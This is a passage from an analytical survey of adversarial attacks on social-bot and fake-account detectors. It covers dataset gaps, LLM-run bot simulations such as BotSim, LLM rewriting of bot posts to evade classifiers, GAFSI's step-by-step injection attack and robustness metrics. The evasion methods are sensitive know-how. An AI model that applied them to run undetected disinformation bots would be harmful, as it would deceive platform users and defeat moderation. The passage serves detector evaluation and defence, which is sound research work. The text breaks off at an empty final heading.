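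The best of the 35 detectors in the TwiBot-22 benchmark reached 79.7% accuracy. Labeling every account human would have scored 86%, if the test accounts have the same mix of humans and bots as the whole dataset.

### What an attack on such data proves

An attack succeeds when it changes the detector's answer, but on these datasets that answer may depend on a pattern that exists only in the data. Giving a fake account a verification badge on TwiBot-20, for example, exploits the labelling rule and doesn't show whether a platform's detector would be fooled. Attacks designed using a surrogate model trained on a public dataset have the same problem. If a model trained on nine datasets does no better than guessing on a tenth, there is little reason to expect that links chosen to fool it will fool a detector trained on a platform's own records.

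Some of the targets labelled as bots may also be real people. When an attack makes the detector classify such an account as human, the correction counts as a successful evasion. Mukherjee and colleagues restricted their targets to bots that the detector had caught, which probably removes some of these cases, but not those where the detector has learned the labellers' errors.

### What nobody collected

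The most basic thing the datasets leave out is the rest of the network. According to the totals in *Fame for sale*, the fakes in Cresci-15 followed an average of 448 accounts each and had 19 followers. In the graph that detectors receive, they average 0.2 links each, because the dataset leaves out the customers they followed. A detector's label is easiest to change for accounts with few links, so an attack that adds one link to such an account looks far more powerful than it would on Twitter.

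Even when a dataset includes an account's neighbours, it may not label them. About 95% of the accounts in TwiBot-20 and 97.5% of those in MGTAB have no label. A researcher can't tell whether a link from a fake account to an unlabelled one is an attack edge, so any homophily ratio for these datasets describes only a small part of the graph.

The links also have no dates. Cresci and colleagues explain that Twitter does not disclose when one account began to follow another. The only way to find out is to download the full list of followers repeatedly, which Twitter's limits on automated requests made impractical even for a small group of users. A dataset that records a network once can't show whether an account followed forty strangers in an hour or over two years. The Renren researchers could date friendships only because the company gave them its records.

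Refused requests, which helped expose the Sybils on Renren, and private signals such as IP addresses are missing for the same reason. An unreturned follow on Twitter is a weaker equivalent of a refused request, and it is visible only if the dataset includes both accounts and all the links between them, which these samples do not guarantee.

Fake accounts that fooled every labeller are the hardest omission to repair, because they are in the data but labelled human. Crowd workers in an earlier test, which the BotSim paper cites, correctly labelled fewer than 24% of a set of sophisticated spambots. TwiBot-20 also excludes the accounts its makers could not agree on, so it lacks borderline cases. A detector trained on mislabelled accounts learns to classify well-disguised bots as human, and its measured accuracy rises when it repeats the labellers' mistakes.

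### Bots that a language model runs

Simulation avoids both the labelling problem, since whoever creates a bot knows that it is one, and the ethical objection to releasing bots among real people. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected a year of posts and comments from six news forums on Reddit and used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini to run 1,000 invented accounts in a copy of those forums.

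Each bot has a persona with an age, education and political leanings, a memory of its earlier posts, and a store of real news and fact-checks. Its goal is to spread disinformation about two wars and US politics while posting about other news as cover. The simulation filters posts by date, ranks those that remain with a recommendation function and shows the bot the feed. The model then chooses an action, such as posting, commenting or browsing on, and the environment updates before the next choice. Qiao and colleagues also had the model match the bots' activity to statistics on real users, such as how often they post and in how many forums.

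They then trained eleven detectors on part of the dataset and tested them on the rest. The table compares some of the accuracies with those of the same detectors on TwiBot-20.

| Detector | TwiBot-20 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost (a feature-based classifier) | 85.7% | 77.5% |
| Recurrent neural network on posts | 71.3% | 50.8% |
| RoBERTa text vectors plus account features | 85.1% | 67.6% |
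| Graph convolutional network | 77.2% | 72.7% |
| Relational graph transformer | 86.9% | 82.3% |
| Simple-HGN | 85.4% | 87.7% |
| BotRGCN | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Same label for all | 55.7% (bot) | 65.6% (human) |

The detectors that read text did about as badly as, or worse than, a detector that labels every account human. Most methods that were effective on older data did worse on BotSim-24, but BotRGCN and Simple-HGN did better, so they are exceptions to the abstract's conclusion that such methods do worse.

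Qiao and colleagues trace this to the simulation's use of recorded human posts, which lets bots reply to humans but means humans never reply to bots. A detector that distinguishes the direction of links can learn that an account with replies from humans is human. To check, they reversed a growing share of the links. Performance fell until about half were reversed and then recovered. They attribute the recovery to the added links from humans to bots. A simpler explanation is that direction carries no information when half the links are reversed, while reversing all of them restores the original pattern with the directions swapped.

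The BotSim-24 training data contains no links from humans to bots, which may be why changing one link hid more than half of the targets when attacks ignored the rules on human followers. Links in BotSim-24 are comments, so a rule about who may follow whom becomes a rule about who may reply to whom. Cresci-15 has a similar gap, as Qiao and colleagues found no links between humans and bots in a sample of its accounts. Such links made up 14.7% of the total in a sample from TwiBot-20 and 2.4% in one from MGTAB.

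The detectors in the table were also trained on bots made by the same model, with the same instructions, as the bots they were tested on, an advantage that platforms can't count on. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) uses a harder test, in which it trains detectors on TwiBot-22 and tests them on BotSim and three other simulated botnets.

BotSim-24 reasonably approximates how a bot run by a language model writes and chooses which posts to answer. It can't show whether people would answer back, whether a platform would have removed the account in its first week, or how a different operator with a different model would behave. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2024) describes a real case of 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT. Classifiers of machine-written text failed on them, much as in the simulation. But the accounts formed a dense cluster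 that replied to and retweeted one another, and this coordination exposed them. Some had also posted tweets that revealed their origin, according to Qiao and colleagues, so this botnet too may be one of the careless ones.

Newer simulators come closer to live conditions. *BotVerse* (2026) feeds its simulated accounts current posts from the social network Bluesky, which makes the content more realistic. Simulations still lack human replies unless real people take part, as they did in the five-day experiment by La Gatta and colleagues.

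### Access to new data in 2026

Researchers could not easily collect the Twitter datasets again. TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22 came from Twitter's API, and in 2023 the company ended the free access that academics had relied on. Older data also become harder to recover. Hays and colleagues left out two datasets that survived only as lists of account IDs, because too much time had passed to look the accounts up.

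The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers two other routes to data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(12) requires these platforms to let qualifying researchers study data that is already public. Under Article 40(4), researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study risks to society in the EU. The detailed procedure for these requests has applied since October 2025. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

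Researchers could in principle use Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act to request data that the public datasets lack, including refused friend requests, the dates of links and the accounts that a platform has suspended. But a platform may ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger the security of its service or expose trade secrets, and it is likely to raise that objection to sharing the signals that reveal fake accounts. Even full access would not provide labels for the fakes that the platform has missed.

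## Why is it hard to design an attack that behaves like real fake accounts?

Better data would make attacks more realistic, but several obstacles would remain even if a platform shared all its data. An attack on a recorded graph only changes entries in a file. Someone running real fake accounts has to win over real people, write posts, serve customers and avoid attention, and the recorded data can't show how those efforts would have turned out.

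### People decide whom to accept

Whether a fake account gains a real contact depends on the person it approaches, so a simulated attack needs a rule for who accepts. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), in *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests*, use a very simple one. They give every real user $v$ a resistance $r(v)$, which is 1 if the user rejects all requests from fake accounts and 0 if the user accepts them all. Their generator then adds fakes to a recorded network whose accounts it assumes are all real:

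1. It picks a group of real users and copies the links among them to make an equal number of fakes. The fakes make up about 10% of the network, and each one has a real user as its model.
2. It counts the model's links to people outside the group. The fake aims for the same number of links to real users.
3. Each fake sends four times as many requests as it needs, because the generator makes a quarter of users non-resistant.
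4. A real user who has accepted a fake links back with a probability of one half.

The fakes can approach real users at random, favour well-connected users and those who have already accepted other fakes, or start with their model's own contacts and work outwards.

The figure of a quarter is a rough guess based on a study that sent friend requests from fake Facebook profiles to students at a large university. Of these students, 18% accepted immediately, 30% declined and 52% were still undecided after two weeks, so the share who would eventually accept could be anywhere from 18% to 70%. However, a quarter is close to the acceptance rate on Renren.

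The rule that each user accepts either every fake or none matters more than the exact share who accept. Suppose ten fakes each want 25 real contacts. Under this rule, the first fake sends 100 requests and learns which 25 people accept everyone. The other nine send requests only to those people, so the ten fakes send 325 requests in total and get 75 refusals. If each request instead had an independent 25% chance of being accepted, they would send about 1,000 requests and get about 750 refusals. Real users probably fall somewhere in between, since the Facebook data behind SybilEdge showed that people differ in how readily they accept fakes.

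The generated fakes are also easy to catch. On a Facebook network of 4,039 users, a simple classifier based on measures such as the number of links and the clustering coefficient reached an AUC of 0.97 to 1.00 against all three strategies, and SybilSCAR reached 0.88 to 0.99. Step 4 may be one reason. Every link between real users in this network runs both ways, but only about half of the links from fakes to real users do. The resulting imbalance between incoming and outgoing links could expose a fake whichever strategy it uses.

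A platform can estimate each user's acceptance rate from its logs, as SybilEdge does. Outside researchers can't, but they can repeat an attack over a range of acceptance rates. They can also replace the two levels of resistance with a graded scale, which Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan say their approach allows.

### A feature vector is not an account

A detector classifies an account using numbers computed from it, and an attack can find numbers that no account could have. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish feature-space attacks from problem-space attacks in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. Let $z$ be an account and $\varphi(z) = x$ the feature vector the detector computes from it. A feature-space attack looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the detector classify $x + \delta$ as real. A problem-space attack looks for a sequence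 of actions $T$, such as posting or editing a biography, that makes the detector classify $\varphi(T(z))$ as real.

Actions seldom change one feature at a time. They also produce side effects, which Pierazzi and colleagues write as $\eta$:

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

Suppose an attack on BotRGCN calls for raising an account's number of posts from 200 to 1,000 while leaving its text vector unchanged. The 800 new posts must contain text, and because the detector averages the vectors of all posts, they would make up 80% of the average. Side effects like this can help or harm the disguise, and an attacker usually can't calculate them in advance.

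Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding limits on features. A feature-space attack guarantees a problem-space one if the attacker also has actions that produce every permitted change in the features. This condition roughly holds for images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately, but not for accounts. Finding no attack in a thorough search of feature space is therefore good evidence that a detector is robust, but a successful attack there shows only a possible weakness. RoBCTRL generates its accounts in feature space, and *My Brother Helps Me* recovers counts and settings but no text.

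Pierazzi and colleagues say that an attack's designer must specify which actions are available, what the altered object must still do, whether it looks plausible to a human inspector, and whether it survives automatic cleaning. A platform could, for example, delete duplicate posts before classifying accounts.

Their own attack shows that these demands can be met for Android malware. It copies working pieces of code from harmless apps into a malicious one and never removes anything, so the malicious functions stay intact. In tests on a dataset of 170,000 apps, it evaded a well-known malware detector and a hardened version of it, typically taking a few minutes per app.

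### Rewriting posts with a language model

Text is the easiest part of an account to change in problem space, because a language model can write actual posts. In *What Does the Bot Say?*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) had LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT rewrite the posts of bots in TwiBot-20. In the simplest version, they asked the model to make a post sound like a genuine user's. In a more elaborate one, the model revised each post repeatedly, using scores from a separate classifier. The models also suggested accounts for a bot to follow or unfollow.

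The published accuracy and F1 together reveal how many bots each change hid. If $A$ is the accuracy, the bots that the detector caught make up this share of all the test accounts:

$$\frac{F_1\,(1 - A)}{2\,(1 - F_1)}$$

Dividing by the share of bots in TwiBot-20, 55.7%, gives the last column of the table, for the detector BotRGCN.

| Change to the bots | Accuracy | F1 | Implied share of bots caught |
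|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 0.766 | 77% |
| Simple rewriting, LLaMA2 | 73.5% | 0.788 | 88% |
| Rewriting with classifier scores, ChatGPT | 70.2% | 0.715 | 67% |
| Unfollowing, LLaMA2 | 65.3% | 0.721 | 80% |
| Unfollowing, ChatGPT | 64.2% | 0.629 | 54% |
| Following and unfollowing, LLaMA2 | 59.6% | 0.539 | 42% |
| Following, unfollowing and rewriting, LLaMA2 | 57.1% | 0.564 | 50% |

Accuracy alone is a misleading measure of how well an attack hides bots. Simple rewriting by LLaMA2 left accuracy almost unchanged, but the detector apparently caught more bots and flagged more real users. Unfollowing suggested by LLaMA2 lowered accuracy by eight points without hiding any more bots. Changes to links rather than text produced the largest reductions in the share of bots caught.

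Detectors that are language models may depend more on wording. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein and Birman, 2026) tested three small language models on the profiles and posts of 1,000 bots and 1,000 humans from TwiBot-20. Rewriting the text lowered the average accuracy of Gemma-7B from 89% to between 57% and 64%, depending on the method. If only the bots' posts changed, the share of bots that Gemma caught fell from 87% to between 23% and 36%.

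Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 91% to between 81% and 89% under attack, but that drop is hard to interpret. When Orenstein and Birman repeated the test without an attack about six months later, the model scored 85%, so even without an attack its accuracy can vary by almost as much as the attack lowered it. Mistral-7B caught fewer than 5% of the bots before the attack, so the attack could barely lower its detection rate.

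Rewriting an account's text doesn't help against evidence that isn't text. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, trained one classifier on text and another on features such as account age and number of followers. Automatically editing text to match how humans use links, hashtags and capital letters lowered the text classifier's AUC from 0.84 to 0.79. Replacing its text features with values drawn from human accounts lowered the AUC to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

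The account-history classifier's score stayed at 0.98 because none of its features depend on the content of the posts. That score probably overstates how well it detects bots. In Katyal's data, 46% of the human accounts were verified, compared with 1% of the bots, so the humans were unusually prominent and easy to tell apart from the bots.

### The fake still has a job to do

A spam account that stops advertising is hard to detect, but it no longer makes money for its operator. Pierazzi and colleagues require an attacker to test that an altered program still does what it did before. Attacks on bot detectors rarely include a similar test of whether the altered account still does what its operator needs.

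Feng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate how similar each rewritten post was to the original, on a scale from 1 to 4, and found that the rewrites generally preserved the content. The method that preserved it best asked a model to summarise how bots' posts differ from humans' and then rewrite posts using that summary. This method evaded detection less well than rewriting with classifier scores. BotPercent, a detector that doesn't use the graph, was 66% to 69% accurate against it, compared with 65% against the classifier-score method.

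Feng and colleagues made no similar check on links, although unfollowing accounts lowered accuracy by an average of 5.0%, compared with 2.5% for following them. They told the language model to pick an account whose removal would make the bot look more human. If the bot had been sold as a follower, that account could be a paying customer. The fakes in Cresci-15 existed only to follow the people who had bought them, so unfollowing a customer would take away what that customer had paid for.

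One solution is to allow an attack only to add things, as in the malware example. Node injection does this by leaving the target's own posts and links unchanged. Another is to score the fake account on how well it achieves its purpose. Le and colleagues trained bots with rewards for reaching more people, and La Gatta and colleagues also rewarded bots for changing opinions.

### Attackers may not know what the graph looks like

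The attacks on bot detectors described so far assume a known kind of graph, usually one with follows as links. A platform could instead link accounts that reply to each other, post the same web address or log in from the same device. An attacker who adds a kind of link the detector doesn't use may have no effect.

Fake news detectors have the same problem in a more extreme form, because researchers build very different graphs from the same records. *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes four types. One links users to the articles they shared, and another links articles that the same users shared. The other two are trees that show how an article spread, one built from the people who shared it and one from their posts.

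Their attack, GAFSI, adds records of sharing and lets each detector turn them into its own kind of link. To make a detector misclassify an article, it proceeds as follows:

1. It trains a surrogate detector on sharing trees and uses the gradient to find which traits of the sharers push the article towards the wrong label. It scores the accounts under the attacker's control by these traits and discards those with low scores.
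2. It trains another surrogate on the graph that links users to articles. From the remaining accounts, it repeatedly picks the one whose link to the article would do the most damage, again judging by the gradient.
3. Each chosen account publishes one post. The attack uses the gradient to decide whether the account shares the article directly or shares somebody else's post about it.
4. It fills each new post with the text of an existing one. From a random sample, it picks the post whose text vector best matches the direction of the gradient.

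The last step avoids the gap between feature space and problem space, because every copied text is one that somebody has already posted.

Zhu and colleagues tested GAFSI on the PolitiFact and GossipCop datasets. The table shows the share of fake GossipCop articles that each of four detectors misclassified, including those it got wrong before the attack. SGA is the gradient attack from the GOttack comparison, which here was planned on the graph of users and articles.

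| Graph | Detector | No attack | SGA | GAFSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users and the articles they shared | GCN | 2% | 77% | 57% |
| Articles shared by the same users | DECOR-GCN | 7% | 64% | 78% |
| Tree of people who shared the article | UPFD-GCN | 2% | 6% | 85% |
| Tree of posts about the article | BiGCN | 4% | 8% | 63% |

GAFSI did worse than SGA on the graph that SGA was designed for and much better on the trees. But part of its lead on the trees comes from how Zhu and colleagues adapted SGA. They attached SGA's new posts to randomly chosen posts and left the new posts empty. In a separate test against BiGCN on GossipCop, GAFSI misled the detector on 12% of articles when the posts it added were empty and 71% when they had chosen text.

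The test on unfamiliar graphs is also narrower than it looks, because GAFSI trains its own surrogates on two of the four types. The attack can also use many new shares. It may add up to one for each person who originally shared the article, so an article with 50 sharers can gain 50 more, all from accounts the attacker controls.

The same idea would suit attacks on fake account detectors. An attack could specify actions, such as posting a certain URL, and each detector would build its own graph from them. In MGTAB, a single post could then create a mention, a hashtag link and a shared-URL link.

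### What counts as unnoticeable?

Most attacks limit the number of links they can change in order to stay inconspicuous. A budget of three changes hardly affects an account with 300 links, but it is enough to remove every link of an account with three. Budgets that grow with the target's number of links, like Nettack's, address this mismatch but let the attack cut any account off from all its original neighbours.

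Statistics of the whole graph are also an unreliable test of whether an attack is realistic. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that repeatedly picking two links at random and swapping their end points can rewire the whole graph without changing its degree distribution, because every node keeps the same number of links.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, instead measure how similar a node is to its neighbours. Their homophily score for node $u$ is

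$$h_u = \text{sim}\left(\sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}},\; X_u\right)$$

where $X_u$ is the node's feature vector, $d_u$ is its number of links, $N(u)$ is the set of its neighbours, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. Unlike the homophily ratio, the score needs no labels.

Chen and colleagues found that node injection badly damages this kind of homophily. As the attack optimises an added node's features, they become less like the target's. A defence can then filter out the attack's links by ignoring links between dissimilar nodes. On the citation network Cora, the injection attack TDGIA lowered the accuracy of the best such defence only from 85.7% to 83.4%.

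Chen and colleagues then changed the attack's objective to

$$\min \; L_{\text{attack}} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|V_{\text{new}}|} \sum_{u \in V_{\text{new}}} h_u$$

where $V_{\text{new}}$ is the set of added nodes and $\lambda$ sets how much their homophily counts. With this change, TDGIA lowered the accuracy of the best defence to 57.0%. The attack became slightly weaker against models without a defence.

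The method wasn't tested on fake accounts, where high homophily (linked accounts resembling each other) may be the wrong goal. Most fake accounts on Renren linked to no other fake account, and a real user who follows celebrities has little in common with them. An attack that made every fake account resemble its neighbours could therefore produce less realistic accounts.

An attack can also easily preserve homophily without being realistic. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) tested a node injection attack that added existing real users to the graph instead of generating new ones. Homophily barely changed, and no attacked graph had lower homophily than the graphs used for training, so a simple check for low homophily would not have detected the attack. But homophily doesn't measure whether those users would have agreed to take part.

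### A new neighbourhood can change the right answer

All these limits assume that a small enough change leaves the correct label unchanged. Gosch and colleagues tested this on artificial graphs, where they could calculate the most probable class of every node. The graphs had 1,000 nodes in two equally likely classes. Each pair of nodes had a 0.63% probability of being linked if they were in the same class and 0.15% if they were not.

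Each link to a given class therefore multiplies the odds of belonging to that class by 0.63/0.15 = 4.2. If a node has three links to its own class and one to the other, its links give odds of 4.2² ≈ 18 to 1 for its own class. Its features might add a little more evidence, say 1.65 to 1, which raises the odds to about 29 to 1. Three new links to the other class divide these odds by 4.2³ ≈ 74, leaving 0.4 to 1. The other class is now more likely, so a classifier is right to change its answer.

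The table shows the share of nodes whose most probable class changed when Gosch and colleagues linked them to nodes of the other class. A budget of "links plus two" allows as many changes as the node has links, plus two, as in Nettack's tests.

| Budget | Weak features | Strong features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 link | 9.1% | 0.2% |
| 3 links | 46.8% | 1.7% |
| Links plus two | 99.4% | 9.1% |

Without links, the best possible classifier is right 68% of the time with weak features and 99% of the time with strong features. The objection is therefore serious only where links supply much of the evidence. Gosch and colleagues also found that graph neural networks often keep their original prediction after the correct label has changed. They call this over-robustness. In one test with weak features, it made up 30% of the robustness they measured for a GCN.

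Fake accounts differ from these artificial nodes because whether an account is fake depends on who runs it, and following forty real people doesn't change that. Every successful attack therefore causes a real error. But if a fake account has the same kind of profile, posts and contacts as a real person, a detector that sees only that evidence can't catch it without also flagging similar real people. The error may then be due more to the limited evidence than to a flaw in the detector.

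When a criminal hijacks a real user's account, by contrast, the correct label does change. A detector that still classifies the account as real despite its new links is over-robust, and a test that counts only changed labels as failures would count this error as a success. Gosch and colleagues reduced over-robustness by combining a neural network with a method that spreads known labels along the links, and they recommend this combination for hijacked accounts.

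### Researchers know only the fakes that somebody caught

An attack modelled on known fake accounts mostly copies careless ones, because those are easier to catch. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 fakes are careless and 200 are careful, and that labellers catch 90% of the careless ones and 20% of the careful ones. The dataset then contains 720 careless fakes and 40 careful ones, so careful accounts make up 20% of all fakes but only about 5% of the known ones. These catch rates are invented, but in a test that the BotSim paper cites, crowd workers caught a similarly small share of sophisticated spambots.

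BOCLOAK reduces this bias by imitating bots that a detector misses, but someone still had to label them as bots. Bots run by language models are even harder to find, and Katyal writes that there is no public dataset of them with confirmed labels.

Detection also changes how fake accounts behave. According to Feng and colleagues, operators responded to graph-based detectors by strategically following and unfollowing accounts. The datasets these researchers used in their tests date from 2022 or earlier, so they may not reflect how bots behave now. Katyal recommends that detectors rely on account age, but this gives operators a reason to buy old accounts, a trade that Katyal acknowledges.

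Researchers can avoid the bias by making their own fake accounts, as in BotSim and the experiment by La Gatta and colleagues, but neither can show what real operators would do next. Platforms can also study accounts that their detectors missed but that were found in other ways, such as by investigating the people behind them.

### How far the published attacks get

The table compares seven methods by the demands above. The last row is the generator from the start of this section, which creates test data and doesn't attack a particular detector.

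| Method | Consent of real users | Possible profile and posts | Does its job | Unknown graph | Check on stealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | Ignored | Adds only features that tend to occur together | Not checked | No | Link counts of the whole graph |
| *My Brother Helps Me* | Not needed for its one link | Counts and settings, no text | Yes, the target stays the same | No | How often detectors flag the added account |
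| RoBCTRL | Not modelled | Feature vectors only | Not checked | No | Statistics of the whole graph |
| BOCLOAK | Gains no human followers, but may need other operators' bots | Copies another bot's features | Not checked, and may delete links | No | Similarity to bots that escaped |
| Feng and colleagues | Changes only whom the bot follows | Yes | Checked for posts, not for links | Partly, since it needs no surrogate | None |
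| GAFSI | Not needed, since the attacker's accounts do the sharing | Yes, copied posts | Yes, the article stays the same | Yes, tested on four types | Only a budget |
| Resistance generator | Simulated | No profiles | Gains real contacts | Does not apply | None, and simple measures expose the fakes |

GAFSI meets the most demands, but it protects news articles and assumes many accounts are available to share them. An attack that hides fake accounts would have to combine GAFSI's approach of adding actions with a model of how people respond to requests. Among the trained bots described so far, only those in the five-day experiment by La Gatta and colleagues had to win over real people, and that experiment used a random forest as its detector, not a graph neural network.

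## How can attacks be used to measure a detector's robustness?

An attack that imitates real operators imperfectly can still be used to measure a detector's robustness, as long as its designers state what it is allowed to do. A robustness score should give how much the detector's performance drops against a specified attacker with a specified budget. Without both, the score can't be interpreted, because the drop can range from zero to complete failure depending on how much of the graph the attacker may change.

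### Which bots count as successes

Suppose a detector catches half of all bots. If a researcher counts every bot that the detector classifies as real after the attack, an attack that does nothing already scores 50%. The remedy is to count only bots that the detector had caught beforehand, and to report how many those were. If the detector catches a share $c$ of all bots and the attack hides a share $a$ of the caught ones, the detector still catches

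$$c\,(1 - a)$$

of all bots, assuming that the attack exposes none that had escaped. The table applies this to three invented cases.

| Case | Bots caught before | Caught bots that the attack hides | Bots caught after | All bots classified as real after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A, no attack | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Detector B | 80% | 60% | 32% | 68% |
| Detector C | 40% | 20% | 32% | 68% |

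Detector C looks three times as robust as detector B by attack success rate, but the two catch the same number of bots after the attack, and B performs far better when there is no attack. A robustness evaluation should therefore report the detection rate along with the attack success rate.

Papers differ on whether to count only accounts that the detector classified correctly before the attack. Yang and colleagues define the goal of their RoBCTRL attack as the number of misclassified targets, including any that were already misclassified. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) describes the success rate as a share of the correctly classified examples, but its formula divides by all examples. For detector B, the rate is 60% under the description and 48% under the formula. The paper reports success rates of up to 87%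 on Twitter bots with an average accuracy of only 77.5%, which is impossible under the formula, so Kireev and colleagues presumably divided by the correctly classified accounts.

### What to compare an attack with

The first baseline is the detector's performance on the unchanged graph. The next is its performance after random changes to the graph. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* used a weak and a strong version of this random baseline. The weak one makes a single random set of changes, while the strong one tries many random sets and keeps the most damaging, running the model as many times as the real attack does. An attack that beats only the weak baseline may do so just because it makes more attempts.

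Simple rules can also make strong attacks. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* introduced L¹D-RND, an attack that needs little compute because it picks nodes by their features and number of links, without gradients or a surrogate model. Against models with a defence, it did the most damage of all the attacks tested in 19 of 45 evasion settings. If a new attack can't beat such a rule, there is no evidence that its extra complexity is worthwhile.

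The detector also needs a baseline. Kireev and colleagues compared their defences with a classifier that ignores every feature the attacker can change, which makes it immune to the attack. On their Twitter data, where they assumed that operators can buy older accounts, likes and retweets, ignoring these features lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so a defence could add almost nothing. On a dataset of financial transactions, it lowered accuracy by seven points, which left more room for a defence to help.

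For a graph-based detector, the equivalent is a classifier that uses no links. If an attack pushes the graph-based detector below that classifier, the platform would be better off ignoring the graph. The comparison matters most on data such as TwiBot-20, where BotHP kept nearly all of its accuracy without its graph neural network.

### Curves over budget

An attack's success rate at one budget, or number of links the attacker may change, can mislead because the ranking of two detectors can change as the budget grows. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) instead plots accuracy against the number of changed links. At each budget, it reports the lowest accuracy from several attacks, since a real attacker would also choose the strongest one. The resulting curve never rises as the budget grows.

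To compare detectors by one number, they measure the area between this curve and the accuracy of a model that ignores the graph, up to the budget $b_0$ at which the two meet:

$$\int_0^{b_0} \left(\text{acc}(b) - \text{acc}_{\text{no graph}}\right) db$$

Suppose the model without a graph is 75% accurate. Detector D starts at 90% and falls linearly to 75% after three changed links per account. Detector E starts at 84% and falls linearly to 75% after ten. The area between the accuracy curve and the 75% line is 22.5 for D and 45 for E. D is better if a platform expects attackers to change only one link per account, at 85% against 83.1%, but E is better from two changes on. E has the larger area, but that number doesn't show where the curves cross, so the curves should be reported with it.

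The number of links added is also a poor measure of an operator's effort. Five new follows take almost no effort, whereas five follow-backs take about 19 requests at Renren's acceptance rate and leave about 14 refusals in the logs. RoBCTRL partly addresses this by setting separate limits on the accounts and the links that the attacker controls. A horizontal axis in requests sent, accounts registered or days waited would show where the attack becomes hard to carry out.

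Kireev and colleagues measured robustness in money. Their attack searches for the cheapest changes that flip a classifier's answer, and they count its profit as the gain from evading detection minus the cost of the changes. Across three types of classifier, the attack succeeded on an average of 80% of the correctly classified Twitter accounts with a budget of $1,000 per account, and on 87% with no limit. When the changes to an account could cost no more than the account would earn, the average was 22%. The prices are estimates, but they argue that a defender only needs a lower bound on the cost, because an attacker who pays more is less of a threat. Their classifiers used account features and no graph, but the same method would work for links.

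### False alarms

A detector can look robust by flagging more accounts, so a robustness score should include the share of real users it flags before and after the attack.

On a platform with a million accounts, 5% of them fake, a detector that catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real users would flag 40,000 fakes and 9,500 real users, so 81% of flagged accounts would be fake. If an attack cuts the detection rate to 32% without changing the false alarm rate, that share falls to 63%. If the attack also raises the false alarm rate to 3%, the share falls to 36%, and most flagged accounts belong to real users. Wang and Gong's attack on LinLBP raised the false alarm rate on a Facebook graph by even more than that.

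Comparing detectors at the same false alarm rate solves most of the problem. Researchers set each detector's threshold on unaltered data so that it flags, say, 1% of real users, and keep that threshold during the attack.

### Chance, time and unfamiliar detectors

Many studies attack 40 or 50 accounts. If an attack hides 60% of 50 targets, the standard error from the choice of targets alone is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.07$$

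or seven points, so the true rate could easily lie anywhere between 46% and 74%. Several random seeds add a further check, since training the same detector twice gives two different models. Repeating the attack with new seeds on the same 50 accounts doesn't remove the error from choosing them, however, and a study needs new targets for that.

The split between training and test data matters as much. In much of the literature, the model trains on the complete graph, including the test nodes, and only the test labels are hidden. A model trained this way could become perfectly robust by memorising the clean graph and ignoring later changes, so Akhondzadeh and colleagues train on one part of the graph and attack nodes the model has never seen. A platform's detector must also classify unseen nodes when new accounts register.

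For fake accounts, the natural way to split the data is by time, training on accounts that joined before a certain date and testing on later ones. The tests of SybilEdge on Facebook used this kind of split. A random split puts accounts from one botnet in both the training and test sets, which makes the detector look better at recognising new fakes than it is. It also lets a surrogate model learn from accounts the attacker could not yet have seen.

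Finally, an attack should be tested on detectors other than the one used to generate it. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, PR-BCD computed its changes on a graph convolutional network (GCN). It beat Nettack in 10 of 15 settings when the victim was also a GCN, but against three other network types it no longer beat even FGA, a simpler gradient attack.

### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

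*Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) sets common rules for attackers and defenders. The attacker has the graph, its features and the training labels, but doesn't know the model or its defence and may query the model only a limited number of times. The defender trains on trusted data without the test nodes and doesn't know what attack will come. In one scenario the attacker edits links, and in the other adds new nodes with a limited number of links each. Zheng and colleagues call the second more realistic, since changing an existing node requires access to it.

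They tested seven types of model, twelve attacks and five defences on five graphs with up to 659,574 nodes. The graphs come from citation networks, Flickr, Reddit and an academic database, and none has labels for fake accounts.

The Graph Robustness Benchmark sorts test nodes by number of links, drops the top and bottom 5%, and divides the rest into sets that are "easy", "medium" and "hard" to attack. On the academic graph, the node injection attack TDGIA lowered the accuracy of an undefended graph attention network (GAT) from 59.9% to 42.4% on the easy set and from 75.8% to 75.0% on the hard one. Almost all the damage fell on sparsely linked nodes, which a single average over all nodes would have hidden. Most bots in the public datasets are also sparsely linked.

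The leaderboard ranks a defence by its weighted average accuracy under all the attacks. The weights are proportional to 1 for the most damaging attack, 1/4 for the next, 1/9 for the third, and so on. If three attacks leave a model with accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70%, its score is 53.5%, compared with a plain average of 60%. A platform might care only about the 50%, because an operator can use the strongest attack every time.

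The models ranked differently from one graph to another. Zheng and colleagues conclude that nobody should judge a model's robustness without considering the data, which is a reason not to apply results from citation networks to social bot detection.

### The 2026 re-evaluation

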